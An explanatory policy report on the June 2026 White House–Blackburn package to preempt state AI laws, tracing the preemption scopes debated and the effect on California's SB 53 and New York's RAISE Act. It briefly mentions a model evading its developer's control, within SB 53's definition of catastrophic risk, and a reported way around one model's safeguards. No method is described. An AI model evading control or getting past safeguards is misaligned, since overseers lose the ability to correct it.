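# Which State AI Laws the June 2026 White House–Blackburn Preemption Package Would Have Overridden

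## How Congress can override state AI laws, and the attempts before June 2026

In June 2026 the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a federal legislative package that would have overridden some state laws on artificial intelligence. In exchange, Congress would have enacted laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas (computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance). No bill text became public that month, so anyone trying to identify the state laws it would have overridden has to rely on officials' statements, press leaks, a draft Blackburn had released in March, and the federal bills offered in exchange.

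State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). Most state AI laws set up study committees, offer guidance to schools or otherwise put no duties on companies, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The preemption fight was over the remaining laws. States had taken up how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

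### Forms of preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" whatever a state's own laws provide. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law, and implied when courts infer the displacement from the statute's structure and purpose.

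Courts infer preemption on two grounds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states may not add their own rules. The Supreme Court has found such fields in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

Obstruction is hard to judge, and it often depends on whether Congress set a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. A federal ceiling is the most that anyone may require, so a stricter state law obstructs it even if a company could easily comply with both.

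Congress can settle much of this in the text by writing a preemption clause with carve-outs, which are categories of state law that the clause expressly leaves in force. The exact words matter because the Supreme Court has given particular meanings to stock phrases such as "related to" and "covering". Even a careful clause may not fully settle which state laws are preempted. Adkins and colleagues cite *Geier v. American Honda*, a 2000 car safety case in which the Court held that federal rules displaced injury claims that the statute's own preemption clause did not reach.

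Judges have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. The Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law, and lower courts have disagreed on this since. Courts therefore could not have depended on the presumption to resolve a vaguely worded preemption clause on AI.

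### One state law under three scopes

The debate in 2026 was mostly about how far an express preemption clause should reach, and the proposals fall into three scopes. A clause with conflict scope preempts only state rules that contradict a federal provision. A clause with subject-matter scope preempts every state rule on a subject the federal law addresses, whether or not the rule contradicts that law. A clause with broad scope preempts most state rules aimed at AI, including rules on subjects the federal law does not regulate.

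Suppose Congress requires online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, an obligation known as a duty of care. Suppose a state law imposes the same duty and also requires platforms to switch off algorithmic feeds for anyone under 16 unless a parent agrees.

If the federal statute preempts only state laws that conflict with it, the state law probably survives, because a platform can comply with both by turning the feeds off. The state law would be preempted if the federal statute gave platforms a right to offer such feeds to teenagers, or if a court decided that Congress meant its duty of care to be the most that states could require. Drafters can rule out that second argument by exempting state laws that give minors more protection.

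With subject-matter scope, the state law is overridden because Congress has legislated on what platforms owe to minors. Even a state law that copied the federal duty word for word would be overridden, and the state's attorney general could no longer sue under it. The remaining dispute would be over how to define the subject. A separate state law on age checks in app stores might survive if the subject is "platforms' duty of care toward minors", but it would be at risk if the subject is "children's online safety".

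Broad scope depends instead on whether the state rule is aimed at AI. An algorithmic feed is an automated system that selects content, so the rule on feeds would be overridden if the statute defined AI widely enough to cover such systems and had no carve-out for child safety. With a narrow definition, the rule might remain in force under a broad clause even though a subject-matter clause would have overridden it. The difference between the two scopes is clearest for a state law on an unrelated topic, such as bias in hiring software. If the federal package has no provisions on hiring, conflict scope and subject-matter scope both leave the hiring law in force, while a broad clause overrides it without providing a federal rule to replace it.

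Most proposals spare generally applicable laws, such as consumer-protection statutes and tort law, which cover AI along with everything else. A state law written specifically for chatbots is not generally applicable, even if its purpose is to protect children.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress began with the broadest version. On 22 May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. This temporary ban, or moratorium, included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that late changes exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties.

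Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its provisions concern the budget. A flat ban on state laws does not obviously meet that test, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional money from the federal broadband program known as BEAD. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this approach, but 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the backers.

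Blackburn, one of the Republican opponents, argued that the pause would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted generally applicable laws, such as those on child online safety and on a person's name, image, voice or likeness. An exempt law still had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

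Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, quoted and attacked the clause in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She argued that technology companies sued over harm to children would call any child-safety law an undue burden on their algorithms. She added that decades-old state laws on robocalls would lose their protection because they treat automatic dialers differently from human callers and so are not generally applicable. Cantwell opposed the deal and gave the clause its broadest reading. The clause is worded so clumsily that a court might have applied the burden condition only to the last item on its list, the common law. But if the condition governed the whole list, a child-safety law would have kept its exemption only if a judge found that the burden was not undue, and the compromise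 would have given Blackburn much less than it appeared to.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise in less than a day. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed the reversal to a letter in which 130 organizations warned that the burden language could still doom state child-safety laws. Cruz would not remove the language. Blackburn said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed preemptive laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that she complained on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass the NO FAKES Act while the states had legislated.

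On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that struck the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption in principle, since Cruz voted to strike his own provision after the deal collapsed.

### The December order and the March framework

Within months, House leaders planned to try preemption again by putting it into the annual defense policy bill, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*. Congress left it out, and McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) says this is why the administration turned to executive action. President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025.

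An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress gave it. The 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* therefore worked indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, make the states on it ineligible for part of the remaining broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs".

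Lawyers doubted that the executive order would override many state laws. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) said federal agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption and advised businesses to plan on continuing to comply with state law. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) also said the administration's legal theories might face significant obstacles in court.

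Six months later, the doubters appeared to be right. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed the order's results in a 22 June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). Only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by creating the task force in January. Commerce had published no list, which left the communications commission with nothing to act on, and the trade commission's statement was more than two months late. The task force had one success, in Colorado, where it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI and a court then blocked enforcement of the state's AI act. Jung doubted that this method would work on a larger scale, because each suit challenges only one law and the government would have a harder time without a private plaintiff. A week earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the White House had given no sign of going to court against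 a state AI law, which is true only if cases started by others are excluded.

MultiState reported that the threat to broadband money led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in their 2026 session. But across the country, legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

The order also directed two presidential advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress, which the administration published on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with exceptions for generally applicable law and a few other state powers. The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is inherently interstate and bears on foreign policy and national security. It also said states should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything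 that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when third parties break the law with their models.

The White House asked for broad preemption. It wanted the states out of AI development, but it opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI and proposed no federal safety rules for developers to replace the state ones. Its "undue burdens" test repeated, almost word for word, the language over which Cruz had lost his deal with Blackburn. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the four-page document had no bill attached and left the old disputes over children and state law unresolved.

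### Why Blackburn's support mattered

By the spring of 2026 the administration needed a statute, and outside reconciliation a bill generally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Republicans held fewer than 60 seats, so they needed Democrats and had little room to lose the Republicans who had balked in 2025. Blackburn had led that revolt on behalf of children and performers, so wavering colleagues would have taken her endorsement as a sign that the new deal protected both.

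From the start, Blackburn had objected to removing state protections before Congress supplied federal ones, so a bill that supplied them could win her over. She also had reason to bargain. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in July 2025 that her reversal had frustrated leaders on both commerce committees and had made the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act much less likely to pass. The White House could help revive both bills. Its March framework already recommended age checks for AI services and suggested that Congress consider federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas.

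On 18 March, two days before the framework came out, Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would have preempted state laws that conflict with its provisions. Alston & Bird (2026) found it broadly in line with the White House's priorities, apart from copyright, the liability of AI developers and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The two sides differed more on preemption than that comparison suggests, because a conflict clause would have left in place many state laws that the White House wanted to override. Jung noted that a House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released on 4 June, gave Congress another option for the scope of preemption.

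Blackburn's side of the June trade consisted of three federal measures. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give online platforms a duty of care toward minors. The Senate's NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The third measure was age verification, and one available bill was the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores and developers to verify users' ages. The three measures did not include the online privacy framework that Blackburn had demanded alongside KOSA in 2025.

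## What the White House and Blackburn were negotiating

Blackburn's office named the federal bills it wanted on the day the talks became public, but said much less about which state laws it would agree to preempt in exchange. Over the next three weeks, her staff, administration officials, advocates who had attended White House briefings and Blackburn herself gave differing accounts of the preemption terms.

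### What Blackburn's office said

Axios' *Scoop* made the talks public on 8 June. A Blackburn spokesperson said the senator was working with the White House "to finalize legislative text of an AI preemption package", and listed the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements among its contents. The spokesperson added that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". A White House official said only that the administration was engaging with government and industry.

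The denial of blanket preemption rules out very little. Even the broad preemption proposed in the White House's March framework had a list of exceptions, so a clause modeled on it would not have been "blanket" either.

Later that week, Audrey Cook, a spokesperson for Blackburn, told Politico that the package would only stop states "from legislating on the same subject matter addressed in the package". Her words appear in politicalnewsz1's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026), a blog's repost of the Politico article on 11 June. Cook described preemption limited by subject matter, and outside observers understood it that way. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* called this a major difference from proposals to stop states regulating the development of AI models. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, read it the same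 way but noted on 17 June that the public still did not know how expansive the preemption would be.

Under Cook's formula, states would lose every subject the package addresses. Her office did not spell it out, but this means each bill Congress added would take another subject away from them. Child-safety groups were asking for additions, above all the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would regulate AI chatbots to protect minors. Adding it would have given minors federal protection from chatbots but ended states' power to write their own chatbot rules for minors.

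### The White House meetings of 8 June

On the day the Axios report appeared, White House officials were already seeking outside reactions to the package. They met four groups that campaign on child safety or sexual abuse: the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. They held separate meetings with technology companies, including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, led the delegation that met the advocates. Aides to the chief of staff and the first lady joined them.

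The fullest account of what the officials told the advocates is Mitchell (2026), *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to sources familiar with the meeting, the officials made one point about KOSA, two about preempting state AI laws, and two about app store accountability and app developers. None of the five concerned digital replicas, although Blackburn's office had listed the NO FAKES Act in both of its statements. The omission may only reflect the audience.

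The two points on preemption had a narrow part, which would have overridden only state laws that contradict KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act, and a wide part, which covered state child-safety laws more generally. The wide part included all state social media protections, such as age verification and parental consent, and "state GUARD Acts", meaning state laws that regulate chatbots to protect minors.

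The White House would have had no reason to list whole categories of state law if it had wanted only conflict scope. Overriding *all* state social media protections for minors goes at least as far as subject-matter scope. Overriding the state GUARD Acts goes further, because the package that officials described contained no federal GUARD Act, which the advocates asked them to add. As the package stood, Congress would have removed state chatbot rules for minors without passing any of its own, unless KOSA's duties on platforms are read to cover chatbots. That is hard to reconcile with Cook's assurance that states would lose authority only over the subjects the package addressed.

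Jon Schweppe, a senior adviser at the American Principles Project who attended the briefing, supports the wide reading. He told Politico that the advocates thought the proposal would override most child-safety rules that states had enacted for technology, and that the groups would accept this only in exchange for strong federal rules on the same topics. But Schweppe and Mitchell's unnamed sources may not be independent, since only a few people were in the room. Neither report quotes a document, so the five points are best treated as advocates' recollection of a briefing.

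An unnamed White House official told both outlets that no one had agreed to anything and that the White House had no position on the proposals discussed. The official also called the meetings "pre-decisional" to Politico. In these statements, the official did not dispute that officials had made the five points. The points were therefore an offer on which the White House wanted reactions. Schweppe likewise said officials had called the package a baseline to which negotiations would add.

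Unlike most opening offers, this one may not mark the outer limit of what the White House wanted. The officials were speaking to child-safety groups, so their silence about state laws on hiring software or the most capable AI models is little evidence of whether they meant to override those too. Politico reported, in an article reposted by politicalnewsz1, that it was still unresolved whether the White House would try to block many state AI rules or stick to narrow issues such as checking the ages of social media users. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that some people in the White House still wanted "a maximalist approach to preemption".

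On 24 June, more than two weeks after the meetings, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House factions were still divided over how broadly any deal should preempt state AI laws. The official's claim that the White House had no position was therefore probably accurate, at least on scope. The White House had moved a little on the other side of the trade. Blackburn said in the same article that it had "signaled its support" for KOSA's duty of care.

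### Blackburn's speech of 17 June

Blackburn told an AI conference in Washington on 17 June that she was working on the bill with Kratsios and David Sacks, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). She said it would include the text of KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, and she organized the rest around her "four Cs": children's online safety, content creators, communities facing high electricity rates and job losses, and censorship and bias in AI training.

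On preemption, she told the audience that "it only covers what is in the bill" and that "States will not be able to legislate on these areas". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would take over much of the enforcement. States could still regulate AI through their attorneys general on consumer protection and other matters outside the four areas.

This is the best-sourced statement from June, because the lead negotiator made it in public and under her own name, after more than a week of reported talks. But it consists of a few sentences from a conference speech, after which she took no questions, and her two remarks on preemption could lead to quite different laws. For example, the bill's only provision on job losses might require companies to report layoffs caused by AI. A state could then still make companies pay severance to workers they replace with AI if preemption covers only what is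 in the bill, but not if it closes the whole area of job loss to the states.

Blackburn presented the arrangement as limited, and it does leave the states every subject outside the four areas, including some on which the White House had wanted to preempt state law. As she described it in her second remark, though, the arrangement would allow no stricter state law within those areas.

### Three bills and four subject areas

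The speech also covered more areas than the bills her office had named. Five days earlier, Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that those bills let Blackburn's office claim to cover children, creators and communities, but that the reports did not mention her fourth priority, the alleged censorship of conservative views by AI models. Her list included that priority by 17 June.

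Even the claim about communities is doubtful. Blackburn had defined each of the four Cs in March, when the third C stood for "conservatives" rather than censorship. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the provisions for communities cover layoffs, data centers and the testing of advanced AI. None of the three bills covers any of these.

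| Area closed to states, according to the speech | Main provisions under that heading in March | Bills named by Blackburn's office in June |
|---|---|---|
| Children's online safety | KOSA; rules for chatbots used by minors; a duty of care for AI developers; repeal of Section 230; product liability for AI | Senate version of KOSA; age verification |
| Content creators | NO FAKES Act; limits on using copyrighted works to train AI; labeling of AI-generated content | NO FAKES Act |
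| Communities | Reports on AI layoffs; agreements with data centers to protect electricity customers; federal evaluation of advanced AI systems | None |
| Censorship and bias | Audits of AI systems for political bias; neutrality rules for AI that federal agencies buy | None |

No reading makes all of these accounts consistent. The package may have grown between 8 and 17 June. More probably, the office had listed only the best-known bills, since its statement said that the package "includes" protections through them and did not present the list as complete. Blackburn may also have been giving her standard speech about the March draft, with the June deal added. On the day of the speech, two sources gave Mitchell a shorter list (KOSA, the App Store Accountability Act, the NO FAKES Act and narrow preemption), and Mitchell wrote that Blackburn had limited preemption to matters related to the child-safety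 bills.

If the package consisted of the three named measures, preemption defined by subject matter would have reached only state laws on children online and digital replicas. If it covered the four areas, preemption would also have reached state laws on data centers' electricity costs, jobs lost to AI and perhaps bias in AI systems. The evidence that children's safety and digital replicas were in the deal is strong, because every account from Blackburn's side includes both, but the only evidence for the other two areas is one speech.

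The scope of the "communities" area was also unclear. In March it included a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control. In June Blackburn mentioned only electricity rates and job losses under that heading. If the final bill had followed the March grouping, a court might have had to decide whether it also preempted state laws on catastrophic risk.

### The claim of a three-year freeze

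Axios reported that a House draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, separate from Blackburn's package, would override state AI laws for three years, give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis, and require some developers to address a model's risks before releasing it. The Next Web credited Axios for its account of the negotiations but attributed the three-year override to Blackburn's package, writing that it "would block state AI regulation for three years".

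The Next Web assigned all three features to Blackburn's package and described the last two in almost the same words as Axios. Its writer probably mistook a passage about one bill for a description of the other. The article is also inconsistent, because it later describes the package as subject-matter preemption affecting specific areas, which is different from a freeze on state AI regulation.

Other outlets also attributed the three-year limit to the House draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appeared on 4 June, four days before anyone reported Blackburn's talks. Biometric Update covered both proposals in one article and mentioned the limit only for the House draft. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the limit applied to state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, and states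 would keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI, so even the House draft was not a general freeze on state AI regulation.

No independent source supports the claim about Blackburn's package. Neither her office's statements nor the reports of the White House meetings and her speech mention a time limit. State laws come back into force when a moratorium expires, but on the June evidence, the package was ordinary preemption, which would have overridden them until Congress repealed it.

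### No bill text in June

Blackburn told the conference that the specifics could emerge as soon as the following week, but they did not. On 24 June, a week after the speech, Axios reported that she and the White House were still working on a compromise and that sources called the process difficult. The Nexus of Privacy's blog post *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*, which follows these bills closely and opposes them, said in a 30 June update that she was still negotiating with the administration. Some child-safety advocates told the Daily Signal that they would not endorse the package until they had seen its language.

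In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft. Negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. The draft is poor evidence of what Blackburn and the White House were discussing in June, because it came three months later and its headline terms differ from those her office listed at the time.

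### The March draft as the nearest text

The closest available text is therefore the discussion draft that Blackburn released on 18 March. A source told Axios that Blackburn had been working on the draft with the White House and expected the negotiation to continue (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026). In June, she still used the draft's name, the Trump America AI Act, for the bill she was about to publish.

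*The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, the draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, addresses state law in three separate sections. Section 441 covers children's online safety, section 734 covers the liability of companies that develop or deploy AI, and section 1701 applies to the whole act.

On children's safety, the law firm Steptoe found that the draft would override state laws only where they directly conflict with the federal standard, and that states could still give minors more protection. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists only one effect of section 1701, that the act does not preempt generally applicable laws that may address AI. Title I, which puts a duty of care on chatbot developers, has no clause of its own on state law. A company that wanted to escape a stricter state duty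 on chatbots would probably have had to persuade a court that the state law conflicted with the federal one.

Blackburn's draft leaves a state law in force unless a particular title displaces it. The March framework, which the White House proposed two days later, does nearly the opposite, overriding any state law that burdens AI unless an exception covers it.

On some subjects, however, her drafts would have preempted state law broadly. The December 2025 version of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, described provisions that would have largely preempted state laws on digital replicas. It also described preemption of state rules on how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, manage catastrophic risk. By March the frontier provision had disappeared from both the summary and the table of contents. So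 Blackburn had been willing to displace state law where she thought a single national standard was workable, but she changed her mind at least once about which subjects qualified.

The March text may also explain what she meant by giving enforcement to the FTC. Under Title I, the commission writes and enforces the rules on minimum safeguards, but a state attorney general can also sue under the federal law on behalf of the state's residents. The attorney general must notify the commission, normally before filing, and the commission may intervene and move the case to federal court. While the commission has its own case against a company, no state may file a new one against that company over the same violation. States would lose control over the content of the rules but keep a secondary role in enforcing them. The passage on state lawsuits is also roughly drafted. It refers to violations by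 a "covered platform", a term that neither Title I nor the draft's general definitions explain, although the duty falls on chatbot developers.

The March draft is a less reliable guide to what was in the June package. It contained the GUARD Act. Blackburn had called that bill and the Senate version of KOSA her red lines in an earlier interview with The Daily Signal, but her office left the GUARD Act off its June list, and the advocates who met White House officials had to ask for it. The June package was also to impose age verification requirements on app stores, while the March draft has no title on app stores and its KOSA provisions call only for a study of age verification.

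The biggest change was to preemption on children's safety. In March a state could go further than Congress, but in June, according to Cook, it could not legislate on the subject at all. Subject-matter scope lies between the conflict scope of Blackburn's draft and the broad scope of the White House's framework, so it looks like a compromise, and Blackburn appears to have given ground on the issue she cared about most. Even this is uncertain, because she told the conference that the bill would include the text of KOSA, which in March came with a section that left stricter state laws in force. If the negotiators had kept that section, states could have continued to protect minors more strictly than Congress did, but those stricter laws would have been preempted if the section had been replaced with one that matched her description of closed areas.

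## Frontier-model safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California and New York had enacted laws on frontier developers by June 2026, and federal lawmakers counted Illinois as a third state with one. The laws address catastrophic risk, the danger that an AI model contributes to mass deaths or enormous damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. None of the measures that Blackburn's office named deals with this subject, so the state laws are a good test of the June package's reach.

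### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that only a few companies can afford. Fine-tuning and other later modifications count toward the total. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

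SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

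A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the danger from models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

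California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

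Under California's SB 53, each company sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can penalize it for departing from what it published. The law does not give the state power to license models or block their release. A law of this kind seldom conflicts with a federal requirement, since a company can usually publish its plans and obey a federal rule as well. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer can then meet its state reporting duty by following them.

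### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in early 2026. The version they had passed in June 2025 was much stricter than California's law. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also defined large developers by their spending on computing power rather than their revenue.

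The amendments brought most of New York's act into line with California's SB 53. New York adopted the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, dropped the ban on risky releases and required published safety frameworks. Its act remained stricter on incident reporting and fines. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers.

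The amended act was already law in June 2026 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so a federal statute passed in 2026 could have overridden it before any company had to comply.

### The Illinois measure

The position in Illinois is less clear. Roll Call reported that Representative Trahan's office, in a document accompanying the House draft, listed frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Tech Policy Press named the same three states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also described three frontier laws as imposing obligations on developers.

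These descriptions show that people in Washington regarded the Illinois measure as similar to the other two, but not that the governor had signed it or that it was in force in June. Under the Illinois constitution, legislators have 30 days to send the governor a bill they have passed, and the governor then has 60 days to sign or veto it. A bill that passed at the end of May, when the spring session normally closes, could have waited until late August for the governor's decision. During that wait, people can easily mistake a bill that has passed both chambers for a law.

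The signing date makes little difference to preemption. Unless Congress sets a cutoff date, a clause that overrides state rules on a subject applies to laws signed before or after it. The content of the measure matters more, so the conclusions below about California and New York apply to Illinois only to the extent that its measure imposes similar duties.

### Catastrophic risk and the June package

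None of the three measures on Blackburn's June list regulates catastrophic risk. Her spokesperson had said the package would preempt state laws only on the subjects it addressed. If so, it would not have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Subject-matter scope depends on what a law regulates, so two laws can bind the same company without sharing a subject. Several frontier developers offer chatbots that teenagers use, and one of them might have argued that KOSA already regulated it. But California's duty to protect model weights from theft has no counterpart in KOSA's rules on addictive features for children.

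The dangers of frontier models nonetheless drew attention in Washington that month. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". About two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon's chief executive reportedly pointed out a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from public use, and the Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on 30 June. The administration also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organizations.

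None of this overrode a state law. The review was voluntary, and export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology but do not affect a developer's duty to publish a safety plan. The episode did give the White House a reason to want a federal statute on frontier models. Trahan publicly drew that lesson, complaining that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. But the accounts of the Blackburn talks from her office, her speech and the advocates whom officials briefed do not connect the package with catastrophic risk.

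### The preemption clause of December 2025

Senator Marsha Blackburn had already proposed preempting these laws in December 2025. According to the section on large frontier developers in her office's summary, her bill would have preempted "state laws and regulations related to the regulation of frontier AI developers" where they concerned "the management of catastrophic risk".

This preemption would have covered a single subject and come with federal duties. Large frontier developers would have had to adopt protocols for catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports about their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would have set up a way for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. The White House science office would have reviewed the rules each year and recommended updates.

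The December proposal appears to have adopted the approach of California's SB 53 at the federal level while barring California from keeping its own version. SB 53 prevents the state's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, in wording very close to that of Blackburn's summary. The proposal's duties also match SB 53's, including the yearly review by a government technology office.

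The package would almost certainly have preempted both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Supreme Court has tended to read "related to" broadly in preemption clauses, so states would have struggled to save even secondary provisions, such as protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers. California's plan for a public computing cluster, also in SB 53, would probably have survived because it does not regulate developers.

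It is harder to say how much protection the public would have lost, because Blackburn published only a summary in December, and it gives no revenue threshold, reporting deadline or penalty for the frontier duties. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) read the clause as preempting state laws on catastrophic risk. It warned companies that they might be exchanging one compliance regime for another at least as demanding. That warning covered the whole bill, which also contained new liability rules and audits, so it is weak evidence that the frontier section itself was strict.

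The clause attracted little notice, partly because Blackburn did not advertise it. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release her office issued with the summary, promised "one federal rulebook" but mentioned neither the frontier duties nor the preemption that went with them.

The March summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office dropped both the clause and the federal duties, and that month's press release did not explain the change. Nothing in the June accounts suggests that either had returned. But if the White House had asked to override state frontier laws in exchange for federal duties, Blackburn had already drafted terms for such an exchange.

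### The duty of care and the Energy Department program

The March draft kept two other provisions that might have displaced state frontier laws. One was a duty of care. Blackburn's summaries describe it as a duty on "AI developers", but the text from her office covers only developers of AI chatbots. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the FTC would have set minimum safeguards.

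Most frontier developers sell chatbots, so the duty of care would have applied to them. It overlaps very little with SB 53, because most victims of an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid would never have used the chatbot. A company could also have both met the FTC's safeguards and published a California safety framework. The duty would have threatened SB 53 only if a preemption clause had defined its subject broadly enough to cover both laws, for example as "the safety of AI systems".

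Title VI, the more serious threat, would have created an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy and required every developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part. The program had no revenue threshold, so it would have covered smaller companies that are exempt from most of SB 53. The department could have demanded a system's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not cooperate could not have released the system and would have owed at least $1 million per day of violation.

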